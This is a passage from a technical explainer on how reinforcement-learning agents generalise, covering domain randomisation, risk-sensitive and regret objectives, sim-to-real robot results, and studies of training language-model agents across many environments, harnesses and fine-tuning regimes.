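As in the icy road example, the mean return depends on the training mix. If the program draws the three friction levels equally often, the fast policy averages 50 and the cautious one about 72, so the agent learns to be cautious. If the two extreme levels are equally common, the fast policy has the higher mean as long as those levels together make up less than 36% of cases.

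CVaR requires the developer to choose α. When α is 100%, CVaR equals the mean return, and as α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst case. In this example, the cautious policy has the higher CVaR when α is below 28%. The developer also has to know how common the bad settings are, because a rare one may fill only part of the worst 10%. Training can also take a lot of computation, because a simple version with α at 10% learns from only a tenth of the episodes it runs.

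Worst-case score and minimax regret don't depend on how often each setting occurs, so they suit a developer who knows only which settings are possible. The drawback is that a rare setting counts as much as a common one. Minimax regret also requires an estimate of the best achievable score in every setting, which may mean training a separate agent for each.

The choice of objective can change how controllers rank. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) compares a conventional controller for a car's powertrain with two learned ones in simulation. The conventional controller had the lowest average error of the three when the settings were random, but the highest when every setting was at one end of its range.

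### Settings in which no policy can succeed

The worst-case objective can fail badly if the range includes an impossible task. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows this with Lava World, a small platform surrounded by lava. The agent has to find a hidden goal within 20 steps and loses 1 point for each step until it does. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a penalty of 15 points. The adversary chooses the goal's location, which can be in the lava.

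The adversary learned to put the goal in the lava. Searching the platform without finding the goal loses the agent 20 points, so it learned to jump into the lava immediately. Domain randomisation produced the same behaviour because most of the possible goal positions were in the lava.

Minimax regret is less sensitive to impossible tasks than the worst-case score is. If the friction example included a floor on which every policy scores zero, both policies would have a worst-case score of zero, and we couldn't use it to choose between them. Their largest regrets would still be 50 and 25. In Lava World, training with regret produced mostly reachable goals, but the resulting agent still wasn't the best on the hardest of them.

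Lanier and colleagues proposed Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR). The developer sets a minimum score, and an adversary that chooses the simulator's settings receives a heavy penalty if no policy can reach that score in them. In Lava World, with a minimum of −10, the resulting agent had the best worst-case score on reachable goals.

FARR proposes settings at random and trains an extra agent for each one to estimate what is achievable, so it could require a great deal of computation when there are many settings. The developer also has to choose the minimum carefully, because if it is too high, the program will discard difficult conditions that do occur in use.

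### Letting a program adjust the range

Mozifian and colleagues tried to find a good range of simulator settings without data from the real system. Their program starts with a very wide range and gradually draws more often from settings in which the agent earns a high reward. A penalty for moving too far from the original range stops it from settling on a few easy cases.

In Hopper, the program narrowed the density of the robot's body from 10–5,000 to 400–4,000, roughly the range in which separately trained agents could succeed. It kept friction values from −3 to 3, although negative friction is physically impossible. The program chooses settings by reward, which doesn't measure whether they are realistic. It may also neglect a real condition that the agent has not yet learned to handle.

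If the developer can test policies on the target system, the results are a better guide. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019) describes a search program that proposes ranges, trains a policy on each, tests the policies on the target and moves towards the ranges that did best. Compared with a default range, this raised average reward by 102% for Hopper and 80% for Walker, another simulated robot. The smallest gains in five runs were 28% for Hopper and 19% for Walker.

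The target in this study was a second simulator, whereas on a real robot every trial would also take time on the machine. The default range gave each setting a variance of 1 regardless of its scale, so it was probably easy to improve on. A developer who starts from careful measurements would probably gain less.

### Policies that work out their settings

An agent that can tell which settings it is facing, like the car that could see the ice, doesn't need to be cautious everywhere. In the friction example, it could choose the better policy for each floor and score 70, 100 and 70. Its average would be 97, higher than either fixed policy's, and its regret would be zero. Even if it lost 3 points per episode testing the floor, it would average 94.

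To infer the conditions it is operating in, the policy needs a memory of recent observations and actions. If a robot's foot slides further than expected after a push, for example, the floor is probably slippery. The developer can include a short history in the policy's input or use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

One way to train such a policy starts with a teacher policy that receives the simulator's true settings. A student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from the observations the real robot will have. Mozifian and colleagues describe another approach, in which the policy takes the settings as an input and a program searches for the input values that work best on the real system. This is easier than retraining the whole policy, but each set of values it tests requires a trial on that system.

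None of this works if the agent's history doesn't reveal the setting before the agent needs to know it, as with hidden ice on the road ahead. A student can't copy a teacher that relies on such a setting, and Lee advises either training a response that works without the information or adding a sensor. The agent's behaviour can also limit what it learns. A robot that walks gently may never slip, and so never learn how slippery the floor is.

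Training also has to give the agent a reason to use its memory. If one way of walking works across the whole training range, the agent gains little from identifying the floor, and it may fail on a real floor that needs a different way of walking. A wider range can therefore help a policy with memory, provided the agent can learn to tell the settings apart. The agents in the Half-Cheetah experiment had no memory, so their poor results don't show how a policy with memory would have done on the same range.

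### Results on real machines

Yonezawa and colleagues tested their policies on a test bench that reproduces the vibrations of a car's powertrain, including the play between its gears. In training, they varied six physical settings by ±50%. They compared three methods: the conventional controller, which assumes nominal settings; a policy trained by domain randomisation; and a combination in which a learned policy corrects the controller's commands. The learned policies ran on the bench without further training. The table gives the tracking errors, averaged over five training runs for the two learned methods. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

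| | Simulation, random settings | Simulation, extreme settings | Bench, normal play (5 mm) | Bench, 50% more play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 0.65 | 1.67 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Domain randomisation alone | 0.95 | 1.48 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Both combined | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

In both bench tests, domain randomisation alone produced about 50% more error than the conventional controller. Combining the two did best, with errors 11% and 2% below the controller's. This combination gives the agent less to learn because the controller already handles ordinary conditions.

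Yonezawa and colleagues partly blame the wide range, which they think left the agent too little practice with each kind of uncertainty. They also suspect motor friction and other effects missing from the simulator. The experiment can't separate these causes, because it used only one set of ranges. The policy network had only two layers of 64 units and trained for only 500 episodes, so a larger network or longer training might have worked with the same range.

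Cha and colleagues tested domain randomisation with the intermediate range on a walking humanoid robot, along with a method that creates disturbances with a small neural network. The network receives new random weights at the start of each episode and converts the robot's current state into extra forces on its joints and body. These forces can imitate effects for which the simulator has no adjustable setting, such as slight springiness in the joints. Half of the simulated robots trained without the forces so that the agent could still learn to walk normally.

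Domain randomisation and the new method did about equally well on an ordinary laboratory floor. The researchers then fitted the robot with heavier feet and extra batteries and had it walk across a soft gym mat 6 cm thick at a commanded 0.4 m/s. They tested three separately trained policies from each method. All three domain-randomised policies fell, while all three from the new method stayed up. Three runs per method is a small sample, but simulated tests on soft, uneven ground gave the same result.

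In this case, widening the existing ranges might not have helped, because domain randomisation varied the ground's friction but not its softness. The new method also did better in simulation on the range that the domain-randomised policies had trained on. It kept the robot walking for the full 20 seconds in 99.7% of 2,048 trials, compared with 94.1% for those policies.

All of these policies appear to have had the same kind of memory, a recurrent network that compresses the robot's recent experience into 24 numbers, so memory alone did not stop the domain-randomised policies from failing on the mat. During training, the network also had to reconstruct some facts that a real robot can't easily measure. These included the extra forces but not friction or mass, and this choice may have given the new method an advantage. The comparison would have been fairer if the domain-randomised policies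 had been trained to infer the settings that were varied for them.

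## Training language-model agents on few or many environments

A language model learns from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, and it can do some tasks in environments where it has never practised. Training on a narrow set of tasks can weaken those abilities. A simulated robot's policy usually starts with random parameters, so it has no earlier skills to lose. To detect such losses in a language model, a developer needs to compare the trained agent with the model it started from, both inside and outside the training environments.

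### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

As in the online shop, the model and its environment take turns until the task ends and a program computes the reward. The studies below mostly use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the model attempt the same task several times, often eight. Each attempt i then receives an "advantage":

A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

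R_i is the reward for attempt i. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, and the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the words the model wrote in the successful attempts more probable and those it wrote in the failed attempts less probable.

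A model uses the same parameters in every environment, so training that changes them to help in one environment can help or harm the model in another. A model that learns to write better search queries may also get better at shopping online. However, if it learns to rely on a list of permitted actions, it may do worse in environments that don't provide one.

### One training environment at a time

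Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two versions of the model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in five text environments:

- **WebShop:** find and buy a product that fits a description.
- **SearchQA:** answer questions with the help of a search engine.
- **TextCraft:** make items from ingredients, as in the game Minecraft.
- **ALFWorld:** do household chores such as heating or cleaning an object.
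- **BabyAI:** move through a grid of rooms and handle objects.

Each agent was trained in one environment and tested in all five. The table gives the 7B model's average scores, out of 100, over eight attempts per task.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
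| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Agents improved far more in the environment they trained in than in the others. The largest gain came from training the 3B model on ALFWorld, which added 78.6 points there and an average of 4.9 in the other four environments. Averaged over the five training environments, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 in the others. Still, 28 of the two models' 40 scores in environments they hadn't trained in rose. Some of the small changes could be noise, because the test sets contain only 90 to 400 tasks.

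The 7B agent that trained on SearchQA gained 18.5 points on WebShop. Xi and colleagues compared transcripts and found that the original model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details.

The worst result came from training the 7B model on BabyAI, which cut its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think this happened because the agent came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at each step. This can't be the full explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The 3B model's ALFWorld score fell instead, from 13.2 to 4.5.

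Generalising to new tasks within the same environment was much easier. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard, according to how often the original 7B model solved them. Training that model on only the easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on just 444 TextCraft tasks raised the score on new ones from 33.6 to 80.9, whereas the video-game agents, which began with random parameters, often needed thousands of levels. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but pretraining probably explains part of the difference.

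### One environment after another, or all at once

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The second round lowered scores in the first environment by an average of 2.0 points. The largest drop was on TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA.

In the paper's full results, agents trained in one environment and then another scored lower in the second than agents trained there alone in 15 of the 20 pairs. The average shortfall was 2.3 points, and the worst case was BabyAI after ALFWorld, at 75.6 instead of 88.8. The paper nevertheless describes scores in the second environment as equal or better. Most of these agents did become good at both environments, with a small loss in each.

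Training on an environment also seems to protect a model's skill in it during later training on another. BabyAI training had cut the original model's WebShop score by 18 points, but a model that had already trained on WebShop fell only from 86.5 to 86.4. Training on TextCraft first gave less protection, and that model's WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0 after BabyAI. A developer should therefore worry most about abilities that the model gained in pretraining and has not practised in any stage of reinforcement learning.

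The order in which an agent trains on environments can affect its performance in environments it has not trained on. Agents trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 on TextCraft and 24.1 on ALFWorld, while those trained in the reverse order scored 25.0 and 14.1. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI is easier to start with because it gives detailed feedback. This result comes from one pair of training environments, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

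Finally, Xi and colleagues trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or with the tasks mixed at random. The two approaches produced similar final scores, and the order of the environments made little difference, although agents forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA than of the other three. They tried only a few orders and plotted the mixed-training scores without giving exact figures. The main advantage of sequential training may be convenience, since developers can add a new environment without starting again.

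### When narrow training erodes other skills

Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) found more damage in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop, ALFWorld or Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
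| Starting model | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| ALFWorld | 73.0% | 15.2% | 14.0% |
| WebShop | 10.8% | 58.0% | 12.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | 48.5% |

Training on ALFWorld raised performance there by 47.2 points but cut success on WebShop by more than half. The training included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, but this didn't prevent the drop on WebShop.

However, the original Llama model almost never succeeded on WebShop, so Liu and colleagues had given it 20 steps of reinforcement learning there to create the starting model. The fall from 34.4% to 15.2% was therefore in a newly learned skill, and older abilities may be more durable.

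Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second starting model, described below, and a fourth environment, SciWorld, where agents carry out experiments in a simulated laboratory. Over both starting models, 16 of the 18 success rates in environments the agent hadn't trained on fell, whereas most of the scores in the study by Xi and colleagues rose. The results differ even for the same pair of environments. Training on ALFWorld raised the 7B Qwen model's WebShop score by nearly 6 points but lowered Llama's by 19. The studies differ in the model, its preparation and many details of training, so the cause is unclear. A developer can't assume from either study that another model will gain or lose skills in the same way.

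### Longer observations and harder plans

Liu and colleagues examined two properties that might explain why some training environments did less damage than others. "State information richness" is how much the agent has to read at each step, which they measured as the average number of characters. "Planning complexity" is how hard it is to plan a long series of actions, which they measured as the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps.

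The training environments were compared by ranking the resulting agents on each test environment not used in training and adding up each agent's ranks. A lower total means that an agent kept more of its other skills. These results are for the second starting model.

| Training environment | Characters per step | Steps per attempt | Success before training | Rank total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 18.0% | 3 |
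| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 14.1% | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 38.3% | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 21.9% | 8 |

The two best environments have both long observations and many steps. WebShop is low on one of these and ALFWorld on the other. Realism doesn't seem to matter much, since the abstract box puzzle did better than the simulated household.

Results from four environments can establish very little, though. Four environments can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a property with no effect has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the observed order. Anyone who considers several properties, alone and in combination, will probably find one that fits. The measure of planning is also hard to interpret. The starting model failed most tasks in every environment, so the average step count consists largely of the 50 steps assigned to each failure, and it ranks the environments in the same order as their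 failure rates. The benefit could come from training on tasks that are difficult for the model, whether or not they need long plans. Liu and colleagues call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

They tested one rival explanation, that agents lose more elsewhere when they learn more in training. Doubling the Sokoban training to 300 steps raised the gain there from 35.7 to 68.4 points, more than the 60.6 points from ALFWorld training, but the rank total only rose from 5 to 6. The longer-trained agent still succeeded on 36.9% of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5% for the ALFWorld agent. The amount learned in training is therefore not the only influence on performance elsewhere, though longer training did lower success on SciWorld from 13.0% to 9.7%, about the same as the ALFWorld agent's 10.0%.

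### Adding irrelevant text

An environment's text is easier to change than its tasks. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as a wall being painted blue, to the text the agent read in about half of its training attempts. They kept the goal, actions and rewards the same.

After ALFWorld training with the added text, the first starting model succeeded on 23.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 15.2% without it. This was still well below the 34.4% it achieved before training, and success on Sokoban dropped from 14.0% to 11.2%. Across the 15 comparisons in environments outside training, 11 success rates rose, three fell and one stayed the same, with an average gain of 2.8 points. Success in the training environment changed by only 0.3 points on average.

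This change is easy to make and has no clear drawback, but the experiment doesn't prove that longer observations help. The added text also varied between attempts, as settings do in domain randomisation, and this variation may have taught the agent to ignore irrelevant details. Adding the same long passage every time would help separate the two effects. The added text could also expose the agent to an environment that is supposed to be new to it. For example, one suggested addition to ALFWorld is a monitor showing a random WebShop page.

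Adding too much text made tasks too hard to learn. Liu and colleagues suggest increasing the amount until success in the training environment starts to fall noticeably.

### Supervised warm-up and step-by-step reasoning

Before reinforcement learning, the second starting model had a supervised warm-up in which it learned to copy recorded attempts. Liu and colleagues needed this because the Llama model succeeded so rarely on SciWorld that it learned almost nothing from reinforcement learning there. The recordings included expert solutions for SciWorld and the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop, even failed ones.

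The warm-up made the skills it covered more durable. With the warm-up, ALFWorld training reduced WebShop success from 38.3% to 30.5%, compared with a fall from 34.4% to 15.2% without it. On Sokoban, which the recordings did not cover, success fell from 14.1% to 9.8% after ALFWorld training, whereas it had risen slightly without the warm-up. The harm to uncovered skills is less certain than the benefit to covered ones, because Sokoban was the only environment left out and its success rates were low throughout.

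Liu and colleagues also trained the model to give its actions directly, without first writing out its reasoning. On ALFWorld, the agent trained without reasoning succeeded on 77.0% of tasks, compared with 73.0% for the agent that reasoned. But it succeeded on only 0.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 15.2% for the agent that reasoned. Success outside training was lower without reasoning in 13 of the 17 comparisons with published figures. Three of the four exceptions were on Sokoban.

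An agent that skips its reasoning may learn habits that work only in its training environment. Some of the difference could also have existed before training, because the published comparison includes only one set of starting scores. Whatever the cause, the ALFWorld result shows that a developer who tests only in the environment where the agent will be used could choose an agent that is slightly better there and miss a severe drop in performance elsewhere.

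### A thousand generated environments

Building environments by hand is slow, so Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, had the language model GPT-5 write them. Their program, Agent World Model, works as follows:

1. GPT-5 invents an application, such as a travel service or an online shop, starting from a list of 100 popular websites.
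2. It writes ten tasks that a user might want done.
3. It designs a database that can support those tasks and fills it with sample records.
4. It writes the tools through which an agent can read and change the database.
5. It writes a check for each task that compares the database before and after an attempt. During training, a language model uses this check and the transcript to decide the reward.

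If a component fails when the program runs it, GPT-5 receives the error message and tries again. The process produced 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks, at about $57 per 100 environments.

To save computation, Wang and colleagues trained on only 526 of these environments, with 3,315 tasks. They tested three sizes of the model Qwen3 on outside benchmarks. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, τ²-bench is a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, and MCP-Universe uses real online services such as maps and financial data. The table gives scores before and after training.

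| Model | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 54.9 → 64.5 | 15.8 → 22.6 | 6.2 → 6.7 |
| 8B | 53.8 → 65.9 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 6.7 → 11.2 |
| 14B | 61.3 → 70.2 | 36.7 → 39.0 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

Every overall score rose, but the gains were uneven. On BFCLv3, the 8B model improved by 26.7 points on tasks that need few function calls and by only 1.1 points on those that need the most. Much of what it learned may have been how to call tools correctly. Its score for recognising when no available function fits the request fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that this happened because their reward penalised the agent for not calling a tool. Even hundreds of environments can share a misleading feature, like the coin that was always at the far right of the level.

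When Wang and colleagues trained the 4B model on only 10 environments, its performance fell sharply. Training on 100 environments gave large gains, and training on 526 gave more. This fits the results from video games, but the number of tasks probably changed along with the number of environments. The full set had about six tasks per environment, so 10 environments would have had only about 60. The experiment can't show whether 3,000 tasks in 10 environments would have worked as well.

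The number of environments is also a poor predictor of how much they help an agent. An 8B model trained on EnvScaler, a rival set of 191 generated environments, scored 39.4 on τ²-bench, compared with 33.5 with Agent World Model. But its score on BFCLv3 fell from 53.8 to 36.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's tasks may overlap with those in τ²-bench.

Consistent tool responses also seem to matter. When the responses during training were generated by GPT-5 rather than computed by a program from a database, the 8B model scored 52.5 on BFCLv3, slightly below its original score, even though the tasks and tools were the same. The generated code doesn't have to be perfect, however. A review of 100 Agent World Model environments found at least one bug in 74 of them, but only about 4% of training attempts ran into an environment error.

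All three benchmarks come from outside the training set. They show the benefit of training on many environments, but not whether training on only one of the 526 would have produced a better agent for that environment.

### Varying the software around the model

An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and record of past steps. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, kept the tasks the same and varied the harness. They made three versions of each of five components:

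- **Instructions:** direct, set inside a fictional product, or told as a story.
- **Tools:** with clear names, related names or meaningless names, the last two with useless extra tools added.
- **Tool output:** plain, or with one of two kinds of irrelevant technical detail.
- **Memory:** the full history, or one of two shortened forms.
- **Procedure:** free, with a plan required first, or with a plan and regular progress checks.

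These combine into 3^5 = 243 harnesses. Bai and colleagues selected 18 so that every version appears six times and every pair of versions from different components appears twice. Any two components have nine pairs of versions, so a balanced set needs a multiple of nine harnesses. A mathematical bound also requires at least 11 harnesses for five components, so 18 is the smallest possible size.

Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters were trained on office-style tasks involving files. The table gives the larger model's results on new tasks of this kind.

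| Training | Original harness | 18 new combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 varied harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Varied training lowered the score on the original harness by 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from noise, and raised the score on the new combinations by 10.5 points. This directly measures how breadth affects performance in the setting where the agent is used. The agent did about as well on the original harness even though it had roughly an eighteenth as much practice with it, since that harness was only one of the 18 used in training. The result comes from a single comparison, with one model, one training algorithm and one set of tasks.

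The new combinations use only component versions the agent had already seen, just as the earlier simulator test combined familiar values of friction and gravity. Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, is a harder test because it comes from outside the set, and the gain there was 3.6 points.

Part of that gain may reflect a poor choice of single harness. Bai and colleagues also trained the 4B model on each of three other harnesses and averaged its scores over three benchmarks. In Claude Code, the model scored 28.6 after training on the original harness and 36.1 after training on the best of the others, close to the 37.2 from varied training. On new combinations, varied training had a larger lead, at 40.9 against 35.8. A developer who can train on only one harness should therefore compare a few candidates first.

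More variety did not always help. With the same amount of training, the 4B model did worse when trained on all 243 harnesses than on the selected 18, even though the larger set included the harnesses used in the test. With 16 tasks in each of 300 training steps, each of the 243 harnesses would come up about 20 times, compared with about 270 for each of the 18. Balance also mattered. On the office-style tasks, training on 18 randomly chosen harnesses gave a score of 47.9 on new combinations, compared with 52.8 for the balanced set. Training on just three harnesses that together included every version of every component gave 48.8.

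### Varying the example solutions

Developers often train a model on supervised examples before reinforcement learning, and a large collection may contain many correct solutions to the same problem. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tested whether it helps to choose solutions that reach the answer in different ways. Their program labels the steps of each solution, such as splitting a problem into cases, and turns the order and frequency of the steps into a list of numbers. It then selects solutions whose lists are far apart. For comparison, the researchers also built an equally large set of very similar solutions.

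The 7B model OLMo3 was trained on two sets of supervised examples, one with more varied solutions than the other. Both versions then received the same reinforcement learning on 384 kinds of puzzle, only 63 of which appeared in the supervised examples. On the other 321 kinds, the model trained on varied solutions solved a larger share of problems at least once in eight attempts, by 16.9 percentage points. It also did better on the 63 kinds in the examples. In total, it solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, while the other model solved only 53 that it missed.

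Both models had already trained on these kinds of puzzle, because the reinforcement learning included all 384. The result shows that varied examples prepared the model to learn more from later practice, but it comes from a single training run per set, and the similar solutions were a deliberately weak comparison. When Zhang and colleagues used three published collections of solutions, their method beat random selection and several other methods by smaller margins, between 1.2% and 10.8% of the average score.

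Varied examples may work by giving GRPO more tasks it can learn from. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G independent attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With eight attempts at a problem, the chance of getting both a success and a failure is 99% when the success probability p is 0.5 but 8% when p is 0.01. Two models with the same average success rate can therefore learn at very different rates. A model that succeeds half the time on every problem learns from almost all of them, while one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest learns nothing.

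Before reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues gave two versions of OLMo3 eight attempts at each of 64 mathematics problems. The version with varied examples gave both correct and incorrect answers on 35 problems, compared with 30 for the other version, although its average score was slightly lower. This is consistent with the explanation, but a difference of five problems is weak evidence.

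Choosing varied example solutions still helped when one model wrote them all, adding 3.4 to 6.2 points on ten mathematics benchmarks, again counting problems solved at least once in eight attempts. Those benchmarks involved no tools or long tasks, so the method may work differently for an agent in a shop. Reliable service also requires solving a problem every time, which is much harder than solving it at least once in eight attempts.

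### Larger models

The models in these five studies have between 1.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, with no consistent effect of size within that range. In Xi and colleagues' study, the average gain outside training was almost the same for the 3B and 7B models. When Bai and colleagues varied the harnesses, the 4B model benefited more than the 30B model under GRPO, but the 30B model benefited more under PPO. A larger model may start with stronger general abilities. Those abilities could be harder to damage, or the model could lose more if they are damaged, but these experiments don't show which.

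Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, generated thousands of environments to train V3.2, a much larger model. DeepSeek did not release the environments or the program that made them, so outside researchers can't repeat the training with fewer environments to measure how much the variety contributed.

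## Combining broad training with training for the place of use

A developer who wants high reliability in one place and good performance elsewhere has four main options. They can train the agent on broad data and then on data from the place of use, or on both at once. They can also keep a specialised policy for each site alongside a general one, or train a narrow policy that signals for help in unfamiliar conditions.

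### Broad training, then fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a broadly trained policy takes four steps:

1. Train a policy on a wide range of scenarios, or start from a model that someone else has trained this way.
2. Collect a representative sample of scenarios from the place of use.
3. Continue training on that sample.
4. After each round, test the policy at the place of use and on the broad set of scenarios.

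Broad training teaches the agent skills, and fine-tuning corrects its expectations. A driving agent that practised on roads with 50% ice may drive too slowly, but it has learned to recover from a skid. Fine-tuning on ordinary trips can then teach it that ice is rare.

Broad training is expensive, but the resulting policy can be used in many places. Fine-tuning fails if the sample is too small or leaves out important conditions, and it can erase skills learned in broad training. Ball (2023), in *Effective offline training and efficient online adaptation*, also warns that naive reinforcement learning on recorded data alone is often a harmful starting point for later learning.

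A few years ago, many researchers preferred meta-learning, which trains an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) compared it with plain fine-tuning in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, they trained agents on up to 10,000 levels for 100 million steps, then gave them 2 million steps on each of 20 new levels. Fine-tuning did best. RL², a meta-learning method that adapts through memory without changing the network's parameters, did not improve at all on the new levels.

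Mandi and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks and had it learn an eleventh. When the arm had no demonstrations of the new task, fine-tuning worked as well as one meta-learning method and much better than another or training from scratch. They point out that earlier tests of meta-learning mostly used variations of one task, such as different friction, which are easier to adapt to than new tasks. A policy with memory may therefore be enough to handle a new floor, but a new task probably requires further training.

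### One mixed training set

A developer can also combine the two kinds of data from the start:

P_train(θ) = λ · P_use(θ) + (1 − λ) · P_broad(θ).

Here λ is the share of training episodes that follow the deployment distribution, and P_broad is the distribution of the broad data. The developer collects both kinds of data, chooses λ, trains one policy and adjusts λ after testing. The agent trains on both kinds of data throughout, so it has less opportunity to forget what it learned from either. In the text environments that Xi and colleagues used, mixed training and training on one environment after another gave similar final scores.

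The drawback is that all the data must be ready at the start. If the developer later adds a new place, they must either retrain on everything or fine-tune after all. The agent also gets less practice in common conditions, which matters when the training budget is small.

Adding broad data can also make a hidden condition more common in training than in use. In the earlier icy-road example, the car should drive fast as long as fewer than 3.7% of trips are icy. If half the training data are representative, with 1% icy trips, and the other half are broad, with 50%, then 25.5% of trips in the mix are icy and the car learns to drive slowly. To avoid this, the broad data would have to make up less than about 5.5% of the mix. Here too, it would be better to keep hidden ice at its real frequency.

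### A specialised policy for each site

When an agent will be used at several sites, the developer can keep the general policy unchanged and fine-tune a copy for each site. A program then selects the right copy, which is easy if each robot or account belongs to a known site. Instead of a full copy, the developer can train a small network for each site that adjusts the general policy's actions.

Training a separate copy of the general policy for each site makes forgetting much less harmful. A copy that works only in shop A doesn't need the skills for shop B, and the general policy remains available for new shops. But each site needs its own representative sample, and a small site may take years to produce one. An operator with twenty sites also has to test twenty policies after every update. The approach fails when the program selects the wrong copy, or when a site changes and its copy no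 longer fits.

### A narrow policy that asks for help

An agent may not need to handle every situation if it can recognise the ones it can't handle. The developer trains it on representative data, adds a signal for unfamiliar conditions, and chooses how strong the signal must be before the agent stops or calls a person. One possible signal is disagreement between separately trained policies, as in the lava experiments by Kenton and colleagues. To choose this threshold, the developer needs some examples from outside the intended conditions, which are rare in representative data.

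Suppose 2% of a shop's requests are unfamiliar to the agent. The agent fails on 70% of those and on 1% of ordinary requests, so it fails on 2.4% of all requests. Suppose a warning signal then diverts 90% of the unfamiliar requests to staff, along with 5% of the ordinary ones. The agent now fails on 1.1% of all requests, but staff have to handle 6.7%. Nearly three quarters of those are ordinary requests that the agent would almost always have handled correctly.

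The downside of this approach depends heavily on false alarms. The approach fails when the signal comes too late or when the agent can't stop safely, as on a motorway. It also can't detect a hidden condition that looks exactly like a familiar one.

### Why fine-tuning causes forgetting

Fine-tuning changes parameters that the network also needs for other tasks, and it doesn't penalise the network for losing skills that the new data doesn't use. Researchers call a severe loss of such skills catastrophic forgetting.

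The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old scenarios or recorded attempts into the new training. If 20% of episodes come from the old scenarios, the agent still earns reward for its old skills, but only 80% of episodes are left for the place of use. Replay also requires access to the old data. A developer who starts from another company's model may not have it, and can't list every skill the model has learned.

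Another remedy penalises distance from the earlier policy. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, give the general form of this objective. With h for the agent's history, as before, it is

J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t] − β · E[KL(π(·|h) ‖ π_old(·|h))].

The first term is the usual expected reward. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old ones:

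KL(π ‖ π_old) = Σ π(a|h) · log[π(a|h) / π_old(a|h)], summed over all actions a.

The divergence is zero if the two policies give every action the same probability. The number β sets the price of moving away. For a single choice, the best new policy is

π(a|h) ∝ π_old(a|h) · exp(A(h, a) / β),

where A(h, a) is the advantage of action a, meaning how much more reward it brings than the old policy's average.

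A strong penalty for departing from the old policy can preserve that policy's mistakes as well as its skills. Suppose a shop's agent checks an order before refunding it in 10% of cases, and checking earns 1 point more than refunding at once. With the penalty's weight, β, at 1, the best new policy checks in 23% of cases; with β at 0.25, it checks in 86%. But if the old policy checked only once in 10,000 cases, the new one would check in just 0.5% of cases even with β at 0.25.

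The penalty also applies only to the histories that occur in fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly protect the agent's behaviour in other situations unless the developer calculates the penalty on some old scenarios too.

### Learning from the policy's own attempts

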